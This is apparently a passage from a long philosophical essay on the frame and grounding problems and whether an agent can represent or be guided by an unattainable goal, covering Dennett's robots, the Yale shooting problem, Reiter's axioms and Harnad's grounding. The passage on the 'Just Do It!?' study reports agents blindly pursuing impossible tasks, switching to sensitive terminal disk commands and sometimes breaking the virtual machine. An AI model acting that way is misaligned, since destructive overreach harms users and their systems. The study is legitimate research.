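# The frame problem, the grounding problem, and whether an agent can model a final goal it can never reach

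## What is the argument that an agent cannot model an unattainable goal?

The frame problem and the grounding problem are long-standing problems in the philosophy of artificial intelligence. The frame problem is how a system that has to act can determine what matters to a decision without examining everything it knows. The grounding problem is how the symbols inside such a system come to be about anything outside it. Most discussion of both concerns beliefs, for example what a robot should believe about a room after it has moved a box, or what makes its symbol for "box" stand for boxes. But a system that acts also has goals, and if it represents them, both problems apply to those goals too.

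The frame problem and the grounding problem together suggest an argument. Suppose that a representation works only if it sorts relevant facts from irrelevant ones and connects to something in the world. A representation of a goal that nothing could ever fulfil seems to do neither. So an agent cannot model such a goal, and a goal it cannot model cannot constrain what it does. If this is right, many familiar goals, including complete knowledge and the good of humanity, could not constrain an agent's actions.

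### Agents, models and goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it believes about the world and what it is trying to bring about. For example, a woman training for the Boston marathon is an agent. The marathon example comes from *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026). Her world model is the part of her that predicts what will happen, including the results of her own actions. It predicts that running thirty miles a week will build stamina and that running ninety will probably injure her. Her policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation she may meet. Under this policy, she runs on weekdays, rests when her knee hurts, and goes to the start on race day.

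An agent can pursue a goal even when its world model is wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about language models that navigate a grid of squares. A model may miss the goal square and still act sensibly given its mistaken map, so the researchers decoded the map from the model's internal activations and judged its moves against that. Since an agent can have a goal and still miss it, the argument about unattainable goals needs more than the observation that the agent will miss.

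If the runner wants to finish the marathon for its own sake, finishing is a final goal. Buying shoes is an instrumental goal, because she does it only to help her finish. (If she runs only to lose weight, finishing is itself instrumental.) The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses these terms in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He describes final goals as "purposes" and contrasts them with intermediary goals, which agents have reason to pursue because reaching them makes the agents more likely to achieve their final goals. He gives examples rather than a stricter definition: an artificial intelligence might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, maximizing the number of paperclips in its future, or calculating the decimal places of pi indefinitely. The pi calculation has no last step, but Bostrom treats it as a goal like any other. He does add, however,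 that to "have" a set of motivations, an agent may need to integrate them with its decision processes.

*Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) discusses both of the problems behind the argument. The frame problem began in logic as the difficulty of describing what an action changes without also listing the countless things it leaves unchanged. Lacing her shoes does not change the runner's age or the length of the course, but a logical description of the act does not by itself imply this. Philosophers broadened the difficulty into the relevance problem of how an agent can tell what bears on its situation without checking everything it believes.

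Nunes and Antunes, like some others, call the frame problem the "framing problem". It is unrelated to the framing effect in psychology, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

The grounding problem is how a system's symbols can be about things in the world without an outside interpreter to supply the meaning. The usual comparison is with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1993) calls the frame problem a symptom of the grounding problem.

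### Four meanings of "unattainable"

An unattainable goal is one that no available course of action will fully achieve. People apply the word "unattainable" to at least four kinds of case, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

An inventor wants to build a perpetual motion machine, one that runs for ever with no energy coming in. This is an achievement goal, meaning that it is either met or not met, and it cannot be met. *Designing for perpetual control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives the impossibility from the conservation of energy. It also reports that people on the forum often reply that nobody can be fully certain even of a physical law, since a new observation might contradict it. If the inventor therefore gives the machine one chance in a billion, it is no more possible than before, but she now believes she is pursuing something very unlikely,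 and her world model may still favour some designs over others.

An agent that wants ever more paperclips has a graded objective, which ranks outcomes as better or worse and need not have a best one. One more paperclip would always be better, so no outcome would count as having finished, but the agent can always tell a better result from a worse one.

A scientist who wants to know the whole truth has a goal that nobody could confirm they had reached. Suppose she somehow came to believe every truth and no falsehood. To confirm this, she would have to rule out having missed a truth, which she could not do by searching her existing beliefs. Strictly speaking, such a goal need not be unattainable. She might reach it and never know, so nothing would tell her to stop.

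A government that aims at human flourishing has an underspecified goal, one whose description leaves open which of several outcomes would satisfy it. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* contrasts the paperclip maximizer, whose goal is complete because it is clear what counts as success, with goals that describe properties whose details an agent must discover by investigation. A more pessimistic view is that there may be no fact about flourishing to discover. Either way, the problem differs from the paperclip maximizer's. Paperclips can be counted, even though the count has no upper limit, whereas an agent pursuing flourishing may not know what to count.

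A precise description of a goal also doesn't guarantee that an agent will know how to pursue it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes an agent that wants a certain scrambling function to give zero as often as possible when applied to a digital record of the universe's quantum state. The goal is definite, but nobody has any idea how to pursue it.

### The argument in numbered steps

Several writers hold parts of this argument, but none seems to have combined them in this form, so the following is a reconstruction.

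1. A goal guides an agent only through a representation of that goal in the agent.
2. To guide the agent, the representation must mark some facts as relevant and others as irrelevant.
3. The representation must also connect to the world, so that it is about some state of affairs.
4. An unattainable goal allows neither the marking nor the connection.

Therefore an agent cannot model an unattainable goal, and such a goal cannot constrain what the agent does.

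The runner shows how the argument is meant to work. Her goal of finishing the Boston marathon makes the state of her knee relevant and the price of copper irrelevant, and her thought of the finish line connects to an actual line across a street. If she wanted instead to finish the race before it starts, no training plan would bring her any nearer to that goal, so it is hard to see which facts about her knee could matter. There would also be no event, past or future, for her thought to be about.

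The closest thing to a source for this argument is a LessWrong essay, *A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis*. The essay describes a goal as "fundamentally, an idea", which a planning agent stores as a symbolic representation of the world state it wants. This representation must be distinct from others to mean anything. If the agent could not tell the desired state from other states, it would have no reason to act, because its goal would already count as accomplished. This gives premise 1 and something close to premise 2. But the essay is a critique of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, and the essay does not object to open-ended goals as such. "More paperclips at time Y than at time X" meets the essay's requirement for a meaningful goal, since it differs from "as many or fewer".

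Two further essays by the same author come closer to premise 4. *The impossibility of a rational intelligence optimizer* claims that an optimizer which ranks measurable states of the world cannot aim at an abstract end such as intelligence, and can only substitute a measure for that end and pursue the measure. *Galatea and the windup toy* adds that an agent can represent what does not yet exist only indirectly, through other signs, as physicists use "the theory of quantum gravity" to mean whatever theory will one day fill a certain role. This account rules out the direct connection that premise 3 might seem to require, but the indirect connection it describes might do just as well.

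A formal version of premise 4 is available, and for impossible end states it is rather good. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an optimal agent, for a given set of goals, as a policy that maximizes the probability of achieving each of them. A bounded agent is one whose probability of success falls short of the optimal agent's by no more than a set margin. Put an impossible goal G into these definitions. For every policy π,

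P(G is achieved | π) = 0.

The highest available probability is therefore zero, and every policy reaches it. If a runner's goal is to finish a race before it starts, training every day and staying in bed are both optimal. The goal therefore rules out no policy, which is the argument's conclusion. But this result depends on scoring policies only by their chance of complete success. Under a graded objective, policies get different scores, so the goal can guide the choice between them.

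The conclusion also follows if goals are defined to exclude impossible states. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as a desired world state or a non-empty set of desired world states. If only possible states count as world states, a perpetual motion machine corresponds to the empty set, and wanting one is not having a goal. But that would settle the question only by stipulation, and the paper does not claim it. The paper instead includes attainability in its definition of being in control, which requires an agent to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It also lists falling into a reinforcing loop of unobtainable goals as one way of losing control, and an agent must be able to set such goals to fall into that loop.

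### Which premise is strongest, and which is most doubtful?

Premise 2, on relevance, looks the safest. A goal that counted neither for nor against any action would make no difference to what an agent did. Abel and Ho describe an experiment that relies on the same idea. A rat learns the way to water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat has had little training and stops going to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal, because the water's location was relevant to what the rat was doing, whereas a mere habit would have continued. Cannon gives relevance a broader role in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, where he interprets the usual worry about artificial intelligence as a worry that it does not take the same things to be relevant as people do. Even a commenter who accuses the semiotic critique of a logical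 error accepts the relevance premise. He objects that there need not be one best state of the world, and that the desired state need not be distinguishable from all others, "merely from some of them".

The claim that goals work through representations also has wide support. Abel and Ho treat goals as representations that combine with knowledge of the world to direct behaviour. But *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. If so, an agent might count as pursuing a goal even though nothing inside it represents the goal, and the argument would fail at its first step.

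Much depends on how direct the connection to the world has to be. Nunes and Antunes define grounding as a process in which an agent updates its world model by experiencing the contexts where a symbol is relevant, with relevance guided by the agent's goals. This definition gives the argument some support, because if goals guide the grounding of other symbols, it is unclear what guides the grounding of the goal itself. But the runner understands "finishing before the start" well enough to know that she will never do it, presumably because she understands "finish", "before" and "start".

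Premise 4 is the most doubtful of the four. It has to hold for perpetual motion, endless paperclips, the whole truth and human flourishing, and the reasons that support it in one case are missing in another. It also conflates what the world makes impossible with what a notation cannot express. Abel and Ho report a proof about reward functions, which represent a goal by assigning a number to each experience. For some ways of dividing an agent's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, no reward function that depends only on the most recent state can rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. Such a division is a goal that a standard notation cannot express, yet the agent could carry out any of the acceptable policies. Since a goal can be inexpressible without being unattainable, premise 4 needs some reason why the one should follow from the other.

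*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) asserts the opposite, that there can be optimizers that pursue any state of the world, "possible or not". In support, it quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that if a system can work out how many paperclips each action would lead to, connecting the answers to its motors is enough to make an agent that seeks paperclips. This works for paperclips because different actions yield different numbers of them. But every action yields zero perpetual motion machines, so the answers can't determine which action to take. Yudkowsky's method therefore shows how an agent could pursue an endless goal, but not an impossible one.

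Tests of software agents provide some evidence on impossible goals. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models as agents that operate a desktop computer, and 30 of its 90 tasks were contradictory or infeasible. One task asked for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, far more than the disk could hold, and another asked for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, decades before the site existed. A language model serving as judge found that the agents blindly pursued the goal on these 30 tasks 87.4% of the time on average, ranging from 70.0% for Claude Opus 4 to 96.6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Some scrolled through YouTube endlessly. When agents couldn't create the partition in the graphical interface, they turned to sensitive disk commands in the terminal, and in some runs they left the virtual machine unable to start.

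The request for 20,000 gigabytes presumably had some effect on what these agents did. A defender of premise 4 can reply that the agents often failed to notice that the request was impossible, so they were pursuing what they took to be an ordinary goal. That covers many of the runs, but Shayegani and colleagues also saw agents recognize that a task was infeasible and then try alternatives anyway. For those runs, the defender would have to argue that the agent was guided by a similar but attainable goal, such as running the partitioning tool or making the partition as large as the disk would allow.

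## What is the frame problem, and what has it to do with goals?

The argument's second premise is that a goal must separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones. This notion of relevance comes from the frame problem, which began as a difficulty in formal logic.

### The problem in logic

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. They wanted a computer program to prove that a plan would reach its goal. One plan was to start a conversation with someone by looking up his number in the telephone book and dialling it. The proof failed because their axioms did not rule out the caller's telephone vanishing while he read the book. They had to add an assumption that he still had the telephone, and they noted that n actions and m changeable facts might require mn such assumptions.

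*The Frame Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example. Two axioms describe the effects of two actions:

- After painting x with colour c, x has colour c.
- After moving x to place p, x is at p.

A red chair stands in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The axioms for painting and moving imply that the chair is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rules out that moving a chair changes its colour. To rule that out, we need a frame axiom: if x has colour c before a move, it has colour c afterwards. We need a similar axiom to establish that painting an object doesn't change its position.

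Every pair of an action and a fact that it leaves alone needs its own frame axiom. Suppose a robot has 10 actions, its world has 20 facts that can change, and each action changes 2 of them. Describing the changes takes 10 × 2 = 20 axioms. But each action leaves 18 facts alone, so describing the non-changes takes

10 × (20 − 2) = 180

frame axioms. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, writes separate axioms for facts that stay true and facts that stay false, and his worst case of 2 × actions × facts would come to 400 here. Whoever writes the axioms must also think of all of them, and the robot must then reason efficiently in spite of their number. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* quotes Hayes's own complaint from 1987: "One feels that there should be some economical and principled way" to give an action's effects without listing everything it doesn't affect.

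### The Yale shooting problem

Classical logic cannot express one obvious remedy, a single default rule that a fact stays as it was unless something changes it. The rule has an open-ended list of exceptions, and in classical logic adding a premise never takes away a conclusion. Suppose a robot uses the rule to conclude that the chair is still blue after the move. If it then learns that the chair was moved into a vat of red paint, it should drop that conclusion, but adding this fact as a classical premise cannot remove it.

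Logicians therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can overturn an earlier conclusion. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* surveys this kind of reasoning and includes a "frame default". McCarthy (1985) agreed with the computer scientist Drew McDermott that "the frame problem proper is essentially solved" by formalizing such reasoning.

About a year later, McDermott helped show that it wasn't so easy. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott pointed out that researchers had mostly not tested whether these logics gave the expected results on practical problems. Their own test case is now famous as the Yale shooting problem.

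Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man who was alive at the start. The axioms include the effects of loading (the gun is loaded) and of firing a loaded gun (the man dies), and everything else has to follow from the default rule that facts persist. One would expect the gun to stay loaded during the wait and the man to die, but the axioms also allow a history in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. Each history has one exception to the default after the loading, since the man stops being alive in the first and the gun stops being loaded in the second. Minimizing exceptions therefore doesn't favor either history, so a logic that does only this cannot conclude that the man dies.

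### Reiter's solution and its limits

Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 doesn't count exceptions. For each fact F, he writes one successor state axiom:

F holds after action a if and only if a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make F false.

In symbols, where do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in situation s,

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ [F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)].

γ⁺ stands for all the conditions under which an action makes F true, and γ⁻ for all those under which an action makes it false. The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if the gun was already loaded and the action was neither unloading nor firing it. Waiting is neither, so the gun is still loaded after the wait, and the shot kills the man.

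The saving comes from the letter a, which ranges over all actions at once. The robot with 20 changeable facts needs 20 successor state axioms in place of 180 frame axioms. Soutchanski adds one axiom per action for the conditions under which the robot can perform it, which makes 30. (He leaves out of the count the axioms that distinguish each action from the others. Their number grows with the square of the number of actions.)

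The method assumes that the listed effects are all the effects there are, a strong assumption that Soutchanski calls causal completeness. He therefore says that Reiter's approach solves the frame problem "sometimes". It works for actions that happen one at a time, have a single definite outcome and take no account of time, provided that whoever writes the axioms has already worked out every indirect effect. *Towards State Update Axioms* argues that even in these cases, Reiter's axioms are optimal only for representing what stays the same, and that drawing inferences from them efficiently is a further task. Researchers have since extended solutions to harder cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the logical problem "more-or-less solved".

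Still, causal completeness means a person has decided in advance which actions can affect which facts. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, which defends a related approach, admits there may be no uniform way to decide this. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have to make these decisions itself.

### Dennett's three robots

Philosophers came to use the name "frame problem" for this broader difficulty, but McCarthy wanted to keep it for the logical problem and invent another name for the generalization. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, complains that philosophers apply the term to "merely superficially related" objections to computational models of mind. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, apologizes to McCarthy and Hayes but uses the name in the broad sense anyway. He suspects that solutions to the narrow problem may only move a deeper difficulty to some other part of the broad one.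 Reiter's later assumption of completeness looks like an instance of this.

Dennett explains the broad problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to fend for itself. It learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb, finds the battery on a wagon, and works out that pulling the wagon from the room will bring out the battery. It does this before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew that, but had not concluded that pulling out the wagon would also bring out the bomb.

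The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as the robot starts to prove that the wagon's wheels will make more turns than there are wheels. So the designers build R2D1, which labels implications as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 is still outside the room, listing thousands of implications to ignore.

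R2D1 may well have labelled every implication correctly, but its mistake was to examine each one to find out whether it could be ignored. Dennett cites the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that adding axioms about relevance to a deductive system makes matters worse, because an axiom can only permit more conclusions. The robot would still derive all the unwanted theorems, along with new ones about their irrelevance. Dennett concludes that an agent has to ignore most of what it knows without first examining it.

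More knowledge would not have saved the robots either. Dennett imagines R1D1 with perfect knowledge of the probabilities of everything it could detect. It knows how likely it is that the wheels will make an audible noise (0.7864), that there will be no live elephants in the room (0.999996), and that the bomb will stay on the wagon (0.997). R1D1 has the right beliefs, but it can't find the one about the bomb among all the others in time. Dennett infers that the frame problem is not the problem of induction, which asks what to believe about the future given the evidence so far.

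### Fodor and Dreyfus on relevance

Jerry Fodor argues that nobody can fix in advance which beliefs an agent should examine. He thinks any of an agent's beliefs could turn out to bear on the consequences of its action, just as a scientist may find evidence for a theory almost anywhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards analogy as the purest case of this, since an analogy carries information between subjects that had seemed irrelevant to each other. He compares the frame problem to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

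Being able to look up anything without searching through everything doesn't explain how an agent works out what to look up. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", out of several billion, in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to type in the two words. An agent would have to work out for itself that bananas and mandolins matter to what it is doing, and the puzzle is how it could do that.

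Fodor also questions the assumption that most things stay the same when an agent acts. He calls a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on. When he switches the refrigerator off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so he has changed an astronomical number of facts. A logician can describe this change concisely, but that doesn't remove the difficulty. The assumption is plausible only for some properties, and Fodor wants to know what principle excludes being a fridgeon.

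One possible answer is that nobody's goals depend on fridgeons. This might not satisfy a metaphysician, but an agent has to decide somehow which properties to track, and its goals are an obvious guide. The example also shows that a goal can concern many things without making many facts relevant. Someone who wanted every particle in the universe to be a fridgeon would only have to think about one refrigerator and its power supply.

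Hubert Dreyfus claims that no set of rules can settle what is relevant. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that it has exposed the shelf. A rule of relevance must therefore depend on the context, and the robot must recognize which context it is in. To do that, it must select the relevant features of its situation, and to select those it needs a broader context, which leads to what Dreyfus calls "a regress of contexts".

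The tea-making robot may escape the regress because it already has the goal of making tea, so it doesn't have to infer from the state of the cupboard that this is what it is doing. A goal can therefore stop the regress, at least for a while. Dreyfus could still ask how the robot would know when to drop the goal, for instance if the kitchen is on fire.

### Four replies

Perhaps an agent needs only heuristics that are good enough. People overlook consequences too, as novice chess players do. Many AI programs use what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy: they update the facts that an action obviously changes and leave the rest alone. The robot updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, but doesn't check whether a spoon was in the cup, because its goal does not directly involve a spoon. Fodor objects that this doesn't explain how to decide what to examine and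 what to leave alone.

He is right about that, but he may be asking for too much. If evolution, training or a clever designer can produce a way of separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones that works most of the time, an agent can cope before anyone has a theory of relevance. It will still sometimes ignore a fact that matters, as R1 did.

Murray Shanahan, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, and Bernard Baars proposed in 2005 that no central process has to judge relevance. They build on Baars's global workspace theory of the brain, in which many specialist processes run in parallel and compete for access to a shared workspace that brings together relevant contributions from different domains. If R1 had worked this way, a process that dealt only with bombs could have interrupted the plan without anything in R1 considering the colour of the walls. This would considerably ease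 the shortage of time. But the process with the most relevant contribution also has to win the competition. If an urgent message about the wheels won instead, the warning about the bomb would not reach the workspace.

Michael Wheeler shares Dreyfus's worry about the regress, and concludes that intelligent action does not rest mainly on explicit rules and stored descriptions. A skilled cook reaches for a cup without first working out that the wallpaper doesn't matter. Wheeler draws on Heidegger and on the situated robotics of Rodney Brooks, whose robots respond directly to their surroundings. Dreyfus is partly persuaded, but objects that Brooks's early robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", since they respond only to fixed features of the environment. To explain how an agent moves from one context to another, Wheeler appeals to a dynamical system in which large numbers of components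 shape one another's effects. This doesn't explain how the agent finds what is relevant, because many systems have components that influence one another and are very bad at finding it. Dreyfus's own account has a similar gap. He holds that familiarity with the world lets people work out what is relevant but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he doesn't explain how.

John Vervaeke and colleagues compare relevance with biological fitness. Fit organisms need not share any one feature that makes them fit, yet biologists can explain how natural selection produces them. Vervaeke and colleagues want a similar explanation of how agents come to find things relevant, a process they call relevance realization. They propose that an agent continually adjusts the balance between competing tendencies, such as exploiting what already works and exploring alternatives. Johannes Jaeger and colleagues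 (2024) argue that no algorithm could fully capture this process, because an algorithm needs a well-defined problem and the world in which an organism must keep itself alive does not come divided into such problems.

This account is awkward for the argument about unattainable goals, whether or not it is right about algorithms. It traces relevance back to an organism's need to stay alive. No organism ever completes that task, so relevance would begin with a goal that has no finished state.

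### Does an unbounded goal make everything relevant?

The robot that makes tea and the robot that cleans the cupboard move the same cup, and different facts matter to each. Relevance depends on the goal. One way to make this exact is to call a fact relevant to a choice if learning it could change which action best serves the goal. Let U be a measure of how well an outcome serves the goal, and let argmax pick out the action or actions a with the highest expected U. A fact f is relevant if it has two possible values, v and w, for which

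argmax E[U | a, f = v] ≠ argmax E[U | a, f = w].

By this test, the position of the bomb is relevant to R1's choice and the colour of the walls is not.

A bounded goal cuts down the search, partly because an agent can finish it. Once the tea is in the cup, no further fact matters to making it. But a bounded goal doesn't remove the frame problem. All three robots failed because of it, even though getting one battery out of one room is about as bounded as a goal can be. R1 did get the battery out, but what it overlooked mattered to its open-ended task of fending for itself, which was the reason for rescuing the battery.

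An unbounded goal might seem to make the frame problem much worse. For the agent that wants ever more paperclips, almost any fact about metals, markets or the weather might some day make a difference of a few paperclips, so it apparently can't dismiss any of them as irrelevant. It would then be in R2D1's position, but without a deadline. A goal that made every fact relevant wouldn't help the agent choose which facts to consider.

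The goal of perpetual motion has the opposite defect, because every action ties for best whatever the facts are, so no fact passes the test of relevance. In the argument's fourth premise, the two defects count as a single failure, but they need different explanations.

The paperclip case is also less bad than it looks, because a fact that might matter some day is not necessarily relevant to the choice the agent faces now. Agents usually search from subgoals. To make paperclips this week, the agent needs wire, and to choose between two suppliers it needs to know about their wire and prices, not the history of metallurgy.

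It can also stop when further thought would cost more than it gains. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's work on limited rationality (1991) treats computation as something with costs and benefits of its own. In a simple version of the rule, an agent should go on thinking only while

E[best expected U after more thought] − (best expected U now) > cost of the thought.

Suppose the supplier that now looks better would give the agent 1,000 paperclips. An hour of research has a 10% chance of showing that the other supplier would give it 1,100, and otherwise wouldn't change its choice. On average, the research gains the agent 0.1 × 100 = 10 paperclips. If the agent would lose 50 paperclips of production in that hour, it should stop and order the wire. The calculation uses only the differences between the options, so the agent's unlimited desire for paperclips doesn't affect the result.

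This rule can still fail when the goal is unbounded, because there is no limit on what a discovery might be worth. Suppose the same hour has one chance in a million of revealing how to make a billion extra paperclips. That possibility adds 1,000 paperclips to the expected value of the research, so the agent should now carry on. Possibilities like this are easy to invent, and an agent that took them all seriously might never order any wire. An agent that wanted only a thousand paperclips could ignore them. But a goal capped at a trillion paperclips would cause the same problem, so the problem comes from very small chances of very large gains, not from the lack of a limit.

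Fodor's question also arises here, since estimating the value of further thought takes thought. An agent that estimated the value of every possible line of inquiry would be repeating R2D1's mistake, so it has to rely on rough expectations about where thinking will be useful. Dennett suggests that people do something like this. They seldom paint themselves into corners, perhaps less because they plan well than because they remember stories about fools who did, and check their progress as they go. An agent with an unbounded goal can also check its progress, for instance by comparing its number of paperclips with yesterday's.

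The frame problem gives only limited support to the claim that an unattainable goal can't determine which facts are relevant, because finding the relevant facts is hard whatever the agent's goal is. An agent with an unbounded goal can't use completing the goal as a stopping point, but it can still stop thinking about a particular choice.

### Miracchi's restatement

Fodor and Dreyfus were mostly arguing about machines that store their beliefs as something like sentences. Engineers now train neural networks instead of writing down the facts one by one, but some philosophers think the frame problem arises for networks too. Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, states the problem in a form that covers both kinds of machine. Her generalized frame problem is how to design a machine that uses information to behave competently at the kinds of tasks a genuinely intelligent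 agent can perform reliably.

Miracchi argues that researchers have usually asked instead how to arrange a system's internal, formal properties so that they mirror the meanings its states are supposed to have. She illustrates the problem with the rule that if a colleague invites you to dinner, you don't show up empty-handed. The invitation may come by email or in conversation, in many different wordings, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. The same words might come from a friend who wants advice on how to invite somebody else, and the bottle you are carrying might be for yourself. She concludes that no formal rule from inputs to outputs captures the dinner rule, because what makes something an invitation or a gift is its relation to people and circumstances outside the system.

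Her updated frame problem is to explain how computation, body and environment can together produce a whole system that is sensitive to relevance. She compares this sensitivity with the regulation of body temperature. Many mechanisms help keep temperature stable, and one can often make up for the failure of another, so the capacity shouldn't be identified with any one of them. She therefore wants researchers to describe the mechanisms in one model and the agent's intelligent use of information in another, and then test by experiment how changes in the mechanisms affect the agent. She and her collaborators applied this approach to six examples from research on legged robots. The approach allows partial progress, since researchers might explain how an agent finds what is relevant in a limited range of situations without a general theory.

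This restatement also bears on the argument's first premise, that a goal can guide an agent only by being represented. Some of the robots that Miracchi describes exploit opportunities for action in their surroundings without explicitly representing them. If a system can respond to what is relevant without explicitly representing it, perhaps it can also have a goal without a separate internal symbol for it. The legged robots don't establish this, but they make it harder to assume that a goal requires such a symbol.

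Miracchi's evidence about AI is now old. She pointed to the difficulties robots had in the DARPA Robotics Challenge and to how poorly neural networks applied what they had learned to new problems. Language models, which have no bodies, can now interpret dinner invitations in many different wordings. This ability counts against her claim that formal systems can mimic sensitivity to meaning only under very specialized conditions, although she could reply that it is still mimicry. Researchers have also begun to test language models directly on both the frame problem and the grounding problem.

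But newer systems do make mistakes like R1's. When Shayegani and colleagues asked agents for an impossibly large partition, the agents often carried on as if the size of the disk didn't matter. Miracchi would trace this brittleness to the gap between a system's formal states and the things they are supposed to be about. This is close to Harnad's view that the frame problem is a symptom of the grounding problem.

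## What is the grounding problem, and is the frame problem a symptom of it?

Harnad named the grounding problem in a 1990 paper, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He was criticizing computationalism, the view that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. A computer can store "the cat is on the mat" and infer that something is on the mat, but only its users connect "cat" with cats. The computer can still be a useful tool, but its users' own thoughts can't get their meaning from an interpreter, because that interpreter's thoughts would need another interpreter, and so on forever.

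### From the dictionary to the zebra

A learner who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up a word but will find it defined only by other words she doesn't understand. *Grounding Symbolic Capacity in Robotic Capacity* (Harnad, 1995) calls this a merry-go-round. A codebreaker might escape it by matching patterns in the Chinese with a language she already knows. But that works only because she knows what the words of her own language are about, and according to computationalism, her first language is just more symbols.

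Even if somebody proved that the dictionary had only one possible interpretation, a reader would still have to supply it. The difficulty therefore does not depend on the dictionary having several possible readings, a point on which Harnad (1993) corrects two critics, Christiansen and Chater, in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*.

Harnad's solution has three layers. The bottom layer consists of iconic representations, which are analog copies of what reaches the senses, such as the pattern a horse casts on the retina. They let an agent judge how alike two things look. The middle layer consists of categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from other things. The agent attaches the name "horse" to these features, which makes the name an elementary symbol. In the top layer, the agent combines elementary symbols into descriptions. If it can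 already identify horses and striped things, it can learn that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognize the first zebra it sees.

The agent learns the features in the middle layer from its mistakes. Harnad imagines a forager who lives on mushrooms, some of which are poisonous. At first they all look alike to her. She gets sick when she eats a poisonous one and goes hungry when she avoids edible ones, and in time she learns to tell them apart. If she moves to new territory, the features she relied on may mislead her, and she then has to revise them. Harnad expects neural networks to do this learning but would accept any method that worked.

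He doesn't claim that grounding is the same as meaning, and he says there is no way to prove that it is either necessary or sufficient for meaning. He is only betting that a robot would have a mind if nobody could distinguish its abilities from a person's, including its ability to recognize and handle the things it talks about. He calls this standard the Total Turing Test. An ungrounded system could pass the ordinary Turing test, which covers only conversation.

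The layers make it easier to satisfy the third premise of the argument about unattainable goals, which requires a goal's representation to connect to the world. "Zebra" connects to the world only through "striped" and "horse", so a goal may not need a direct connection if the words that describe it have one. Harnad extends this to words for things that don't exist.

### Harnad's diagnosis of the frame problem

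*Problems, Problems* (Harnad, 1993) starts from a typical failure. A program correctly says where the lamp and the table are in a room, and people say that it knows what is in the room. Then somebody leaves, and the program behaves as if everything in the room had ceased to exist. A person who doesn't know where the lamp is lacks only one fact, but nothing that understood rooms could make the program's mistake. The mistake therefore casts doubt on everything people said the program knew.

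Harnad thinks people should have doubted from the start that the program understood rooms. They had tested it on a small amount of data, which many different interpretations fit, and they chose a very generous one. He compares the data to a single billiard shot, which many theories could explain, although far fewer could explain every possible collision between two bodies. According to Harnad, a frame problem arises whenever new evidence shows that people have been overinterpreting the system all along. Any new data might provide that evidence, not just data from an action such as leaving the room.

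An engineer can repair the program by adding a sentence that says rooms keep their contents when people leave. Optimists hope that after enough repairs, the program will make only the mistakes that people make too. Harnad expects new failures to keep turning up because he thinks the program's symbols connect to the world only through their users. In his view, preventing these failures would require grounding the symbols in the system's own ability to deal with real things.

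Harnad is surely right that people overinterpret programs, but this better explains why the failure surprises them than why the program fails. People can also overinterpret a system that has contact with the world. Suppose a robot with a camera learns to sort horses from cows on a farm where the horses are always in the field and the cows are always in the barn. It may have learned to tell fields from barns instead, and its owner will find out when it mistakes a horse in the barn for a cow. The owner overinterpreted the robot just as badly as the users overinterpreted the program, even though the robot learned from real animals.

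The last step of the argument is also weak. Even if adding sentences only postpones the next failure, it doesn't follow that a connection to the world would prevent that failure. Harnad presents this step more as a prediction than as something he has shown.

### Rival diagnoses

Harnad contributed to an exchange in the journal *Psycoloquy* about a 1991 book on the frame problem edited by Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes. He opens with the reasonable complaint that the problems were multiplying. J. van Brakel had listed a family of them, including the persistence, qualification, ramification, planning and relevance problems. Hayes and Ford added the inference, perception and updating problems, and regarded many items on the list as distinct.

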